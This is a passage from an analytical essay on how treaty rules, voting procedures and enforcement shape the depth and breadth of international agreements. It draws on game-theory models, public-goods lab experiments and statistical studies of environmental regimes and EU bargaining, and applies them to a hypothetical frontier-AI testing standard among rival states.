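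This penalty has to be credible, as A and B's penalty on C does. Once a state has refused to join, the members may prefer not to impose it, because restricting trade has economic costs for them too. Barrett thinks the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, were credible mainly because its members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. A similar fear could make trade restrictions credible for AI if developers were likely to move their riskiest work to states without a testing rule.

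Penalties for staying out also raise a question of fairness. A state that gets nothing from other states' restraint isn't free riding by staying out. A penalty above 3.5 would still force it to join, leaving it 3.5 worse off than if nobody had proposed a treaty. Barrett regards sanctions as acceptable only against free riders, which is one reason he thinks they often need to be combined with payments. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008), he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

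Payments alone help much less here than under unanimity. The four original members could pay a fifth state 2.5 to join, and its restraint would be worth 4 to them. But once five states are acting, any of the original four could leave, pay nobody and still receive 4. Barrett therefore concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve.

The result changes if the four states are bound to one another for other reasons. Harstad's example is the European Union, whose members cannot easily opt out of a treaty that the rest have joined. Four states in that position could pay the other six 2.5 each, 15 in all, and still end up with 2.75 each instead of 0.5.

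Members can sometimes discourage leaving just by choosing how long a treaty lasts. In one of Harstad's climate models, countries invest less in clean technology when new talks are close, because a country that has already invested will be asked to accept a tighter limit. A long treaty avoids this. But if one country drops out, the others may prefer a short treaty, hoping the country will soon return, and the resulting drop in investment also hurts the country that left. A country that expects this has less reason to leave, so the group can have more than three members.

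### Small groups, unequal duties and modest targets

If nobody can impose large penalties, negotiators have to trade depth against participation. The competing recommendations for how to do this depend on different assumptions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, favour building an organisation in stages, starting with the states that want the deepest cooperation and admitting others later. They argue that this "sequential construction" greatly eases the trade-off between breadth and depth, and they test the claim against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Their approach fits with the lock-in described earlier, since newcomers join when a strict rule is already in force.

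But the order of entry makes no difference in the ten-state example. The fifth state gets 4 outside and 1.5 inside whether the others invite it at the start or ten years later. Starting small works only if members get something that outsiders cannot have, as European Union members get access to a large market, or if states come to want stricter rules as they watch the first members apply them.

The small groups that Victor recommends need members who have similar interests and together account for most of the problem. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, note that the G20 countries produced about 80 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, so a treaty among them could have done most of what a universal treaty could. A small group seems better suited to frontier AI than to climate change because so few states host the leading developers, though those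 states' interests may also be the hardest to reconcile.

An agreement can also include reluctant states without lowering the standard for keen ones. In an example based on Harstad's, with the rising costs described above, four keen states are willing to do three units each and six reluctant states only one. If the keen states act alone, each gains 4.5. If all ten adopt a common rule of one unit, each gains 8.5. If each state does as much as it is willing to, the keen states gain 10.5 each and the reluctant ones 16.5. In this example, a broad agreement is shallow only if all states must have the same obligation.

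Unequal obligations work if the states keen on binding standards don't mind others doing less. Those concerned with relative gains probably would mind, and they may insist on equal obligations even when unequal ones would make everyone safer.

A more surprising suggestion is to ask less of everybody. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus published the argument in 2008, and Harstad restates it in a simple form. Suppose that treaty members count each other's gains at only a fraction *w* of their own when they set their obligations. A group of *m* members then asks each for *w*(*m* − 1) units of restraint, and members are willing to stay as long as

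*m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

With ten states and the same rising costs, the results are as follows.

| Weight on other members' gains (*w*) | Largest stable group | Restraint by each member | Total gain to all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| 2/9 | 10 | 2 | 160 |

Each member does two units in every case, because a lower weight has two effects that cancel out exactly. It reduces what each member does in a group of a given size, but it also lightens the burden of membership enough for others to join, and each member must do more in a larger group. All ten states end up doing two units each, which only three would have done under the stricter approach. Their gain is still far below the 405 they would get if all ten did nine units each, but no treaty in this model could hold them to that.

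Modest obligations are also easier to honour. In Harstad's repeated version of the model, states respond to any breach by abandoning the treaty for good. Members will comply with the strict treaty only if they value the next period at least half as much as the present one, but when *w* is 2/9, they need to value it only one ninth as much. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also finds that coalitions can be large, and can grow over time, when members cooperate only in part.

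A modest target's advantage comes entirely from the extra states it brings in. If only three states matter, all three will join the strict treaty, and each will gain 2. Cutting *w* to one half would reduce each state's restraint to one unit and its gain to 1.5. Harstad finds that the strict approach is better when there are few potential members, or when many would join whatever the terms. If only a handful of states host frontier developers, this argument for modest terms is weaker for AI standards than for climate treaties.

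### Treaties that ask for little

A treaty can have many members and a good record of compliance while changing little of what its members do. Many scholars in the early 1990s had concluded that states generally keep their treaties with little need for punishment, and that most breaches come from vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. On this view, compliance is high because most treaties require only modest changes from what members would have done anyway.

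Their main example is nuclear arms control. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any, and let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both superpowers could comply without giving up much of what they had planned.

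Downs and colleagues also show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to retaliate for two periods if the other cheats. Larger cuts make cheating more profitable, so they require threats of longer retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

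They acknowledge some cases that seem to contradict their claim. The strategic arms reduction treaty that followed the Cold War cut warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. They doubt that the cut was as deep as it looked, because the comparison is with the plans of a political system that no longer existed. They may be right, but their claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

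The same doubt would apply to an AI standard. If every frontier developer already gave outside evaluators ten days with each new model, a treaty requiring ten days would have perfect compliance and little immediate effect. It could still stop developers from cutting the period later, when competition became fiercer, but a comparison with current practice would miss that effect.

Defenders of shallow treaties would add that a shallow treaty can lead to a deeper one. Victor cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in the 1940s with simple agreements that suited its members' interests. Governments dealt with the easier problems first, gained confidence in one another and went on to harder ones. He expects the 2015 Paris climate agreement to develop the same way. He also draws on studies of European agreements on acid rain and North Sea pollution, where governments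 were wary of binding promises they might not be able to keep. They aimed higher when promises were non-binding, and they had to explain any shortfall at regular reviews. If AI negotiations went the same way, insisting on a binding standard from the start could make the standard weaker.

Hovi and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that an effective climate agreement needs incentives for countries to join with deep commitments, to stay in and to comply. They think governments are unlikely to accept all three kinds of incentive, even if they begin with a small group and build up gradually. The Paris Agreement came two years after they wrote, but its pledges are not legally binding, so it does little to refute their argument.

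The history of trade rules partly supports both sides. As Victor says, a modest agreement became a demanding one, but enforcement grew along with it. Downs and colleagues recount that under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling or an authorisation to retaliate. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s and created the WTO, they removed this veto before relying on the stricter rules. Rulings and retaliation now go ahead unless every member objects.

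## What laboratory experiments show

Economists have tested parts of these models by paying people, usually students, to play simplified negotiations in a laboratory. Most of the experiments build on the public-goods game. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a joint project, keeping the rest. The experimenter doubles the tokens in the project and divides them equally among all four players, regardless of who contributed.

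A player who contributes a token gets only half a token back, so contributing it leaves that player with less than keeping it would, whatever the others do. Each player ends up with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 40 if everyone contributes everything. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end up with 30 each and the free rider with 50.

Some experiments add a lowest-common-denominator rule to the game. Before contributing, each player proposes a minimum contribution, and the smallest proposal becomes compulsory for everyone, though players may contribute more.

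### Why a binding minimum can raise contributions

This rule gives even a reluctant player a reason to propose more, so it need not produce a weak result. Suppose three players propose 20 tokens and the fourth is choosing between 5 and 6. If the fourth proposes 6, all four players contribute one more token each. The experimenter doubles those four tokens to eight, and the fourth player's share is two. The fourth player has contributed one more token and received two, a gain of one, and the same is true of every further step up to 20.

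A player whose proposal isn't the smallest loses nothing by raising it, because the smallest still applies. So no player can do better than to propose 20. Without the rule, a player could save tokens by holding back and still benefit from what the others give, but under it a low proposal also reduces what the others give.

The result is this good only because all four players want the same high minimum. If A, B and C used the rule to set their testing standard, each would propose its own ideal, and the standard would be 20, the lowest of the three. The experiments therefore test whether people can settle on a strict rule that would benefit them all, not whether a party that wants a weak rule will accept a strict one.

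### One minimum, tailored duties or separate pledges

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared a common minimum with two other ways of negotiating. They recruited 500 people in Munich and put them in new groups of four for each of five rounds. In the main experiment, the players started with 200, 120, 100 and 80 units of money and received 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 units respectively for each unit that anyone contributed. Players could stay out of the negotiations and contribute whatever they liked, while those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals on their screens.

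Some groups negotiated individual pledges, as governments did for the Paris Agreement. Others tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each participant, much as governments tried to set national emission caps in the Kyoto talks. The rest used the smallest-proposal rule. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the level that would maximise the group's total earnings.

| What players negotiated | Joined the talks (%) | Contribution, enforced (%) | Contribution, not enforced (%) |
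|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own pledge | 83 | 45 | 34 |
| A separate amount for each player | 88 | 48 | 34 |
| One minimum for everyone | 82 | 83 | 52 |

The participation figures come from the enforced version. A strict common minimum makes it more tempting to stay out and free ride, but almost as many people joined talks on a common minimum as joined talks on individual pledges. When all four players joined, they committed to 96 per cent of the best level.

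Only 43 per cent of the negotiations over tailored agreements ended in agreement, but those that did reached 87 per cent of the best level on average. Many packages would have made everyone better off, but each player preferred one in which the others paid more. Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the problem, since most players said afterwards that they hadn't needed longer. In this experiment, giving everyone a veto led to deadlock more than to weak agreements.

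The numbers chosen for the experiment favoured the common minimum. The two least willing players wanted a minimum of 75 units, which was also the best level for the group as a whole, and the other two wanted 85. The least willing players therefore had no reason to pull the result below 75.

Players' willingness also depended on how many others the rule would bind. A player who receives 0.4 for each unit anyone contributes gets back 1.6 when four players each contribute one more unit, but only 0.8 when two do, so in a group of two this player's best proposal is zero. Reducing the number of parties, as Victor recommends, can therefore make a willing party reluctant if the agreement was worth having because it restrained the excluded parties.

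Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran the experiment with four identical players. The common minimum and the tailored agreements then produced nearly the same contributions, 57 and 58 per cent of the best level. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the common minimum had done better among unequal players mainly because it gave them an obvious point to agree on. That is plausible, but much of the gap closed because contributions under the common minimum were 26 percentage points lower than among unequal players. Only 63 per cent of the identical players joined the common-minimum talks.

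The researchers are cautious about applying their results to a treaty among 192 countries, because some governments will not want an ambitious climate policy and including them under a smallest-proposal rule would prevent any cooperation. They suggest that a few major economies should start with a common carbon price, then use border taxes and financial support to bring in others.

### When some players benefit much more than others

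Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules*, found that a common minimum can work badly when its benefits are very unequal. In their experiment, 336 students in Magdeburg played ten paid rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round. For every token contributed, two players in the group received 0.7 tokens each, and the other two received 0.3 each.

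Both types would still earn the most if everyone contributed 20. But the low-benefit players would gain only 4 tokens each from such an agreement, while the high-benefit players would gain 36. The students tried several rules, with these results in the last five rounds.

| Rule | Average contribution (out of 20) | Earnings of low-benefit players | Earnings of high-benefit players |
|---|---|---|---|
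| No minimum | 3.9 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Same minimum for everyone | 6.4 | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| Separate minimum for each type | 6.8 | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| Shares that equalise earnings | 9.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

Under the common minimum, players proposed about 10 tokens on average over the ten rounds, but the smallest proposal, which became the group's rule, averaged 4.2. In 78 per cent of cases a single player, usually one with low benefits, set the minimum.

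Kesternich and colleagues suggest that low-benefit players may have kept the minimum down because they disliked how much more the others would gain. The low-benefit players may also have expected the high-benefit players to contribute extra anyway, which they did, by about three tokens a round. Whoever had set the minimum tended to propose more in the next round, while the others tended to propose less.

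One rule let each type of player set a minimum for itself, much as a group of keen states might make its own agreement. The two high-benefit players had identical interests and the most to gain. They should have chosen a minimum of 20 tokens, since each would get back 1.4 for every token they both contributed. By the last round, only 3 of the 18 pairs had a minimum of 18 or more, and seven had none.

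Under the most successful rule, each of the four players proposed a total for the group, and the smallest proposal was divided so that everyone would earn about the same. For totals up to about 44 tokens, each high-benefit player supplied 45 per cent and each low-benefit player 5 per cent. By the last round, 14 of the 18 groups had agreed on a total that required at least 18 tokens from each high-benefit player. The low-benefit players earned more than under any other rule, and the high-benefit players earned about as much as under the common minimum. Unequal contributions thus made the most reluctant players more willing to cooperate, which is consistent with Harstad's model of keen and reluctant states.

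The common minimum did much better in Munich than in Magdeburg, although the Munich players were unequal too. At the best common minimum, the biggest winner gained less than four times as much as the smallest in Munich, but nine times as much in Magdeburg. The Munich players could also revise their proposals in response to one another before committing. Either difference could explain the better result, and neither experiment tested them separately.

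### When players can stay out

Kesternich's players could not leave, but *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) studied what happens when players can, using larger groups of ten. A player who contributed *q* points lost *q*², so each further point cost more than the last, and every point contributed by anyone gave all ten players 10 each. A player acting alone did best by contributing 5 points, but the group did best if everyone contributed 50.

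The experiment involved 500 students, 100 for each of five rules, and each group stayed together for ten paid rounds. Under one rule, coalition members had to contribute whatever was best for the whole coalition, which was 5 points for each member it had. Another rule halved this amount to test Finus and Maus's suggestion that modest duties attract more members. A third let members propose a minimum and applied the smallest proposal to all.

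| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| Coalition with the full duty | 3.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Coalition with half the duty | 3.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Coalition with the smallest proposal | 5.1 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| Smallest proposal, nobody can stay out | 10 | 22.1 | 27.5 |

The coalition with the full duty attracted about three members, the number theory predicts. Halving the duty should have raised membership to six, but membership did not rise and contributions fell by almost a third. This seriously weakens the case for modest targets, at least when somebody else sets them.

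More players joined when members could set the minimum duty themselves. Members could see how many others had joined before proposing a minimum, so joining did not commit them to a burden in advance. But larger coalitions tended to set minimums further below what would have been best for them, and players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. The trade-off between depth and participation that the models predict appeared even though players could set their own terms.

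The smallest-proposal rule did best when participation was compulsory. Some of those groups eventually reached the best possible level, while others remained stuck because one or two players kept proposing too little. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, stress the difference between compulsory and voluntary participation, and conclude that their evidence supports the pessimistic theories of coalitions. Treaty negotiators cannot make participation compulsory, so the voluntary version is the better guide to their prospects.

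Giving up unanimity inside a coalition may not help much. In Dannenberg (2012), coalition members set their commitments by unanimity, a qualified majority or a simple majority. The voting rule affected the depth and breadth of cooperation but made no significant difference to the players' total welfare.

Early agreements among a few parties do not reliably lead the others to cooperate. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, players representing high and low emitters could make side deals before everyone negotiated together. Committing early did not necessarily promote cooperation, and the two types' demands moved further apart. Each type tended to take advantage of the other's concessions by offering less itself. A leader coalition that restrains itself unconditionally risks the same response.

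### Promises that nobody enforces

In most of these experiments, a computer enforced players' commitments. When Schmidt and Ockenfels removed enforcement, pledges rose from 40 to 65 per cent of the best level among players who negotiated individual pledges, but their contributions fell from 45 to 34 per cent.

Unlike the governments in Victor's European cases, these players did not face regular reviews. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether reviews matter. Their players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed to a public good, and some groups reviewed what their members had pledged and done. The reviews were more likely to change targets and pledges than contributions, and any increase in contributions was fairly small. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore urged climate negotiators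 to start work on other kinds of agreement alongside the Paris Agreement. A rise in pledges is poor evidence of a rise in effort, although governments that deal with each other for decades may care more about a bad review than students do.

Even without enforcement, contributions under a common minimum averaged 52 per cent of the best level, more than either of the other methods achieved with enforcement. Many players honoured the minimum although they had nothing to gain by doing so. Enforcement raised contributions by 31 percentage points under the common minimum, compared with 11 under individual pledges and 14 under tailored agreements, so it helped most where players had agreed to something demanding.

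Players don't always manage to set up their own enforcement. Dannenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues in which coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for an outside enforcer. Average contributions fell, contrary to theory. In another experiment, by Kosfeld and colleagues, players could set up a body to punish free riders, but they were less likely to do so when some players tried to stay out of it.

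### How far governments resemble the players

The students in Munich earned about €20 each and those in Magdeburg about €11. A student who misjudges a proposal loses a few euros and can try again in the next round, whereas a government may be bound by a treaty for decades. Students also decide for themselves, while many governments need a legislature's approval. Small stakes don't necessarily make students more cooperative than governments, since a government with more to lose from failure might also work harder to avoid it.

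A real standard also contains more than one number. Once the Munich players had to agree on an amount for each participant, more than half of their negotiations failed, even though they could see what every proposal would earn them. Negotiators of an AI standard would have to settle testing periods, inspections and security rules without knowing exactly what each would cost or how much it would improve safety. They might do better to seek one simple requirement for everyone, though a requirement simple enough to agree on might leave out much of what makes a model safe.

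The players were not strategic rivals, either. A player who earned more gained no power over the others, and many players gave more than the rules required. A rival state might count another state's gain as its own loss. In the basic game, where all players benefit equally, raising the minimum by one token earns each player one token, so a player who subtracted half of a rival's gain from their own would still want the highest minimum. In the Magdeburg game, the same increase earns a low-benefit player 0.2 tokens and a high-benefit player 1.8, so a low-benefit player who subtracted more than a ninth of one high-benefit player's gain would want no minimum.

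## What statistical studies of treaties find

Treaties show how real governments behave, but researchers can only compare the treaties that governments chose to make. Voting rules and treaty terms are not assigned at random, which limits what these comparisons can show about Underdal's law.

### How often one party can block a decision

The 79 per cent figure for unanimity and consensus in practice and the 47 per cent figure for written rules come from the International Regimes Database. Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published the results in 2006. Hovi and Sprinz reprint the full breakdown.

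| Decision rule | Written rules (%) | Rules in practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27 | 21 |
| Consensus | 20 | 58 |
| Qualified majority | 22 | 8 |
| Simple majority | 3 | 1 |
| Other voting, weighted or unweighted | 3 | 0 |
| Right to opt out or object | 10 | 7 |
| No decision rule | 14 | 3 |

The table's percentages are shares of coded entries, not of treaties. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) describes the database, which covers 23 regimes on subjects from whaling to the ozone layer. Its compilers split the regimes into 92 cases, separating distinct parts of a regime and the periods before and after a major change. Two experts independently coded 80 of the cases and a single expert coded the other 12, making 172 sets of answers. One case can have several decision rules, so the table summarises 1,634 entries for written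 rules and 1,291 for rules in practice, and regimes with more rules count for more.

The gap between 47 and 79 per cent comes entirely from consensus, which is nearly three times as common in practice as on paper. Many delegations that could vote evidently prefer not to. This doesn't necessarily give every party a veto. If A and B could outvote C on the testing rule, C might let a rule of 50 pass without objecting because it expects to lose a vote. But if A and B would never call a vote, perhaps because they need C's cooperation later, C can still hold them to 40. The percentages don't distinguish between these situations.

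They also describe decisions within existing regimes. A new treaty binds only the states that consent to it, whatever voting rule it sets for later decisions.

Formal vetoes are less common outside environmental regimes. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, cite Blake and Payton's count, in which 35 per cent of 266 organisations decided by unanimity or consensus in 2004. They also report that majority voting has spread since 1980. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, finds a widespread and abrupt rise in consensus among 219 organisations. The two trends are hard to reconcile, though the researchers used different samples and classified rules differently.

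### Whether strict treaties lose members

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested the common belief that deeper treaties attract fewer countries. The 211 environmental treaties and protocols they studied were open to every country, and by 2006 each had between 1 and 180 ratifications. They estimated how the number of ratifications varied with a treaty's terms, controlling for its subject and how long it had been open.

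They measured depth by recording only whether a treaty had each of several features. The table gives their main estimates, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications (%) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30 | −49 to −4 |
| Monitoring | +6 | −22 to +43 |
| Enforcement | +6 | −22 to +44 |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29 | +1 to +65 |
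| Assistance for all members | +79 | +21 to +165 |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648 | +362 to +1,111 |
| Its own secretariat | −34 | −56 to −3 |

Treaties with numerical targets had fewer members, as commonly expected, but those with monitoring or enforcement did not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that they found little evidence of a dilemma and that negotiators need not weaken global treaties to attract members. However, the estimates for monitoring and enforcement are imprecise, and both are consistent with a treaty losing a fifth of its members. The researchers also acknowledge that many enforcement clauses may be too weak to deter anyone.

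Recording only whether a feature exists loses a lot of information. A treaty requiring a 1 per cent cut in pollution and one requiring a 50 per cent cut both count as having a specific target. Bernauer and colleagues tried finer scales, but most treaties did not fit them and the coding became much less reliable.

Ratification counts can also overstate how widely a treaty's strict targets were accepted. The Kyoto Protocol had 109 ratifications, against a prediction of 64, but its targets applied only to the countries on a particular list, so the rest could join without accepting any. This fits Gilligan's (2004) model, in which depth and participation trade off only if every member must adopt the same policy. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on GATT and the WTO, notes that the few studies comparing different agreements have found little support for such a trade-off.

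Each country also counts once in these figures, so a testing treaty would appear to have succeeded if it gained forty members that have no frontier developers and lost one of the leading countries that host them.

Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether countries prefer treaties that let them keep a veto. They expected treaties whose main body decides by unanimity to attract more members, since joining would mean giving up less control, but they found no significant difference. Countries may care less about vetoes than expected, or negotiators may have chosen majority voting only for subjects where countries did not mind it.

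### Whether majority voting improves results

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young tested whether regimes do better without a veto in a comparison of the International Regimes Database and the Oslo-Seattle data. The Oslo-Seattle data contain 44 cases from 14 regimes, and 37 of the cases were usable. Majority voting had at most a weak connection with success. The study used partial correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and here control for one other factor at a time. In the Oslo-Seattle data, they averaged 0.01 for changes in behaviour and 0.08 for solving the problem. In the larger International Regimes Database, they averaged 0.17 for compliance and 0.10 for improvement in the problem.

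More demanding tests gave similar results. Majority voting was associated with higher compliance in all five models of the larger database, but the result passed even a lenient test of significance in only one. Its estimated effect on the underlying problem was negative in four of six models. Neither dataset is well suited to finding an effect, because regimes decided by majority in only 12 per cent of the Oslo-Seattle cases and 18 per cent of the cases in the other dataset.

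The effect also seems to depend on which states hold power. Breitmeier and colleagues report that moving from consensus to qualified majority voting helps mainly, and perhaps only, where the states pushing for action are stronger than those resisting it. Removing a state's veto doesn't help the states pushing for action if they can't persuade enough others to vote with them. Majority voting on AI standards would likewise achieve little if the states with the leading developers were reluctant, even if they accepted that they could be outvoted.

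The nature of the problem mattered too. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the odds of a substantial improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one in favour when a capable regime dealt with a well-understood problem on which interests did not sharply conflict, but eight to one against when a weak regime dealt with a poorly understood problem on which interests conflicted. Negotiations between rival AI powers over uncertain dangers would probably start much closer to the second case.

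Legally binding rules were associated with smaller contributions to solving problems. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments become less willing to make rules binding as the content gets more demanding. If this fully explained the result, the most demanding rules should be less likely to be binding, but the data only weakly support that. The result gives reason to doubt that making a standard binding is enough to make it effective.

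Sommerer and colleagues found a clearer effect of majority voting, but on a different outcome. They counted the decisions of the main bodies of 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011 and compared each year's output with the organisation's own earlier average. Organisations whose formal rules provided for more majority voting increased their output more over the long run. A move from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of the majority voting scale was associated with a rise of 0.14 in an index where 1 means output in line with the past. The index uses logarithms, so this does not mean 14 per cent more decisions. In the European Union, a rise of 0.04 between 2010 and 2011 amounted to about 120 extra decisions.

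In the short run, extending majority voting had no comparable general effect. It raised output in organisations that already used it widely, but was associated with lower output in those that relied on consensus.

These figures count decisions without measuring how strict they are. A body that replaced one demanding standard with five vague resolutions would appear to be doing better. Output can also rise under the same voting rule when members' interests change. Sommerer and colleagues note that the UN Security Council became more productive in the 1990s because the great powers vetoed fewer proposals after the Cold War.

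### Where European Union bargains end up

Studies of the European Union come closer to testing how strict the agreed rule is, because they compare decisions with what each participant wanted. Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, in *The European Union Decides* (2006), measured participants' positions on contested issues, their power and how much they cared. With this information, researchers can predict the result as a weighted average:

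predicted outcome = Σ*psx* / Σ*ps*,

where *x* is a participant's preferred outcome, *p* is its power and *s* is how much it cares, and Σ means adding up over all participants.

In the testing example, equal weights give a rule of 50, the average of 80, 50 and 20. If C cares three times as much as each of the other two, the predicted rule falls to 38, which is still almost twice as strict as C's ideal.

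Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén contrast two kinds of model in the same book. Procedural models start from the formal rules, such as who proposes and who can block, and add assumptions about informal practice. Bargaining models focus on the informal negotiations before the formal decision. Bargaining models have usually predicted European outcomes more accurately, and the weighted average has predicted well compared with more complicated models. This is evidence against the stronger reading of Underdal's law, because the average equals the reluctant member's ideal only if members who want more have no weight.

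The data are weaker evidence about unanimity because they include 111 issues, from 44 proposals, on which a qualified majority was enough, so no single government had a veto. European governments also negotiate with one another constantly, so one that gives way now can expect something in return later.

Even where C has a veto, a result of 38 would be consistent with Underdal's original sentence, since C will accept anything up to 40. A result of 50 would be consistent only if C received something for its consent or thought failure would be worse than having no rule. How bad failure would be seems to matter in practice. On 35 disputed issues from later European reforms, a procedural model performed well when it assumed that failing to agree was a bad outcome. Earlier procedural models may have done badly partly because they overestimated the appeal of the default outcome.

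The comparison also favours averages for two statistical reasons. On a scale from 0 to 100, a prediction of 50 can be wrong by at most 50 points, while a prediction of 0 or 100 can be wrong by 100. Averages are also less sensitive to mistakes about what governments want. If researchers put C's ideal at 30 instead of 20, the equally weighted average rises only from 50 to 53, but C's predicted ceiling rises from 40 to 60.

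An accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model has the process right. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, in *Bargaining in the European Union* (2004), point out that researchers had tested models of how governments shift their positions only by comparing predicted and actual decisions. A weighted average of governments' positions could predict the outcome correctly whether the reluctant government was persuaded, received a concession on another issue or feared losing a vote. The difference is important for negotiators of AI safety standards because rival states may not be able to count on persuasion, concessions on other issues or the threat of a vote.

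### Treaties that never enter the data

The most serious problem, which affects nearly all these studies, is that their datasets contain only finished treaties. Underdal's law predicts that reluctant parties will block strict proposals or weaken them before anyone signs. Blocked proposals are therefore missing from the data, and weakened ones appear only in their weakened form.

Comparing only finished treaties can understate how much strictness reduces membership. Suppose, as a made-up example, that governments consider ten mild proposals and ten strict ones. All the mild proposals become treaties with 100 members each. Three strict proposals, on subjects where few governments object, become treaties with 90 members each. Negotiators abandon the other seven, which would have attracted only 20 members each. A researcher comparing the finished treaties would find that strictness reduces membership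 by 10 per cent. If all twenty proposals had become treaties, the strict ones would have averaged 41 members, 59 per cent fewer than the mild ones.

Bernauer and colleagues replied to this objection that if negotiators had fitted every treaty to the interests of nearly all countries, ratifications would not vary so much between treaties. Their argument rules out only an extreme version of the problem, because negotiators can abandon the strictest proposals and still produce treaties that appeal to some countries more than others. The researchers also repeated their analysis for groups of countries that differed in income, population and type of government, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a few powerful countries explain the findings, but it can't show what would have happened to the missing treaties.

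They concede that they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries. The estimated drop of 30 per cent for numerical targets is therefore more likely to be too small than too large, and the finding that such targets deter countries is fairly secure. Their broader conclusion that negotiators need not water down treaties is much less secure. It may hold for countries deciding whether to ratify a finished text, but they accept that the dilemma could still exist while governments are choosing topics and bargaining over terms, which are the stages that Underdal's law describes.

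The figure of 648 per cent for assistance has the opposite problem. Negotiators are more likely to offer money or technology when a treaty needs many developing countries, and such a treaty would probably have had many members anyway. Still, the effect was larger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if assistance persuades them to join. It is reasonable to believe that assistance increases membership, but not that it multiplies it by seven. The result is also weak evidence about whether money could persuade a rich state to join if it fears falling behind a rival.

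Governments choose voting rules as well as treaty terms. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) links governments' willingness to give up their vetoes to the range of subjects an organisation covers and the size of its membership. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) finds that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members is also related to an organisation's design, but only in general-purpose organisations. If governments accept majority voting where they already expect to agree, organisations that use it would be more productive even if the voting rule had no effect.

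Sommerer and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each organisation with its own past, which controls for differences between organisations that don't change over time. This makes their link between majority voting and output more convincing than one based on a simple comparison of organisations. But governments may extend majority voting when they have already started to agree more, in which case the organisation's output would have risen anyway.

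Strict wording is also an unreliable guide to how much a treaty changes behaviour. A numerical target may require only what governments had already planned, as Downs and colleagues argued about arms control. The experts behind the two regime databases tried to account for this by judging what would have happened without each regime. In the International Regimes Database, regimes with deep and detailed rules had better compliance (average partial correlation 0.40). This appears to contradict the claim that compliance is high only because treaties require little. But members that comply easily may be more willing to add rules, so depth could be a result of good compliance as well as a cause.

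Expert judgements vary too. The Oslo-Seattle experts thought the states pushing for action had the advantage in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent in the International Regimes Database. The choice of regimes explains part of the difference, but the experts also disagreed about regimes that appear in both datasets. In about 70 per cent of those disagreements, the International Regimes Database experts put the states pushing for action in the stronger position.

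The evidence that consensus does not prevent success is less vulnerable to these problems. The International Regimes Database contains many regimes that met their goals despite deciding by consensus or unanimity. Where regimes used consensus and the problem improved considerably, experts judged the regime's contribution very strong in 26 per cent of cases and significant in another 44 per cent. This shows that governments can sometimes achieve a good deal without giving up their vetoes. The percentages don't measure how likely a new consensus regime is to succeed, because they leave out failed negotiations and regimes whose problems did not improve.

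## Treaties that went beyond the least willing party

The record of a single negotiation can sometimes show why a reluctant government changed its position, which comparisons of finished treaties cannot. The most useful case for AI is the Basel Accord of 1988, in which bank regulators from twelve countries agreed how much capital an international bank must hold. The accord set a common safety standard for firms that competed across borders. Japan, which had most of the world's largest banks, was the least willing party.

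### Why regulators wanted a common rule for banks

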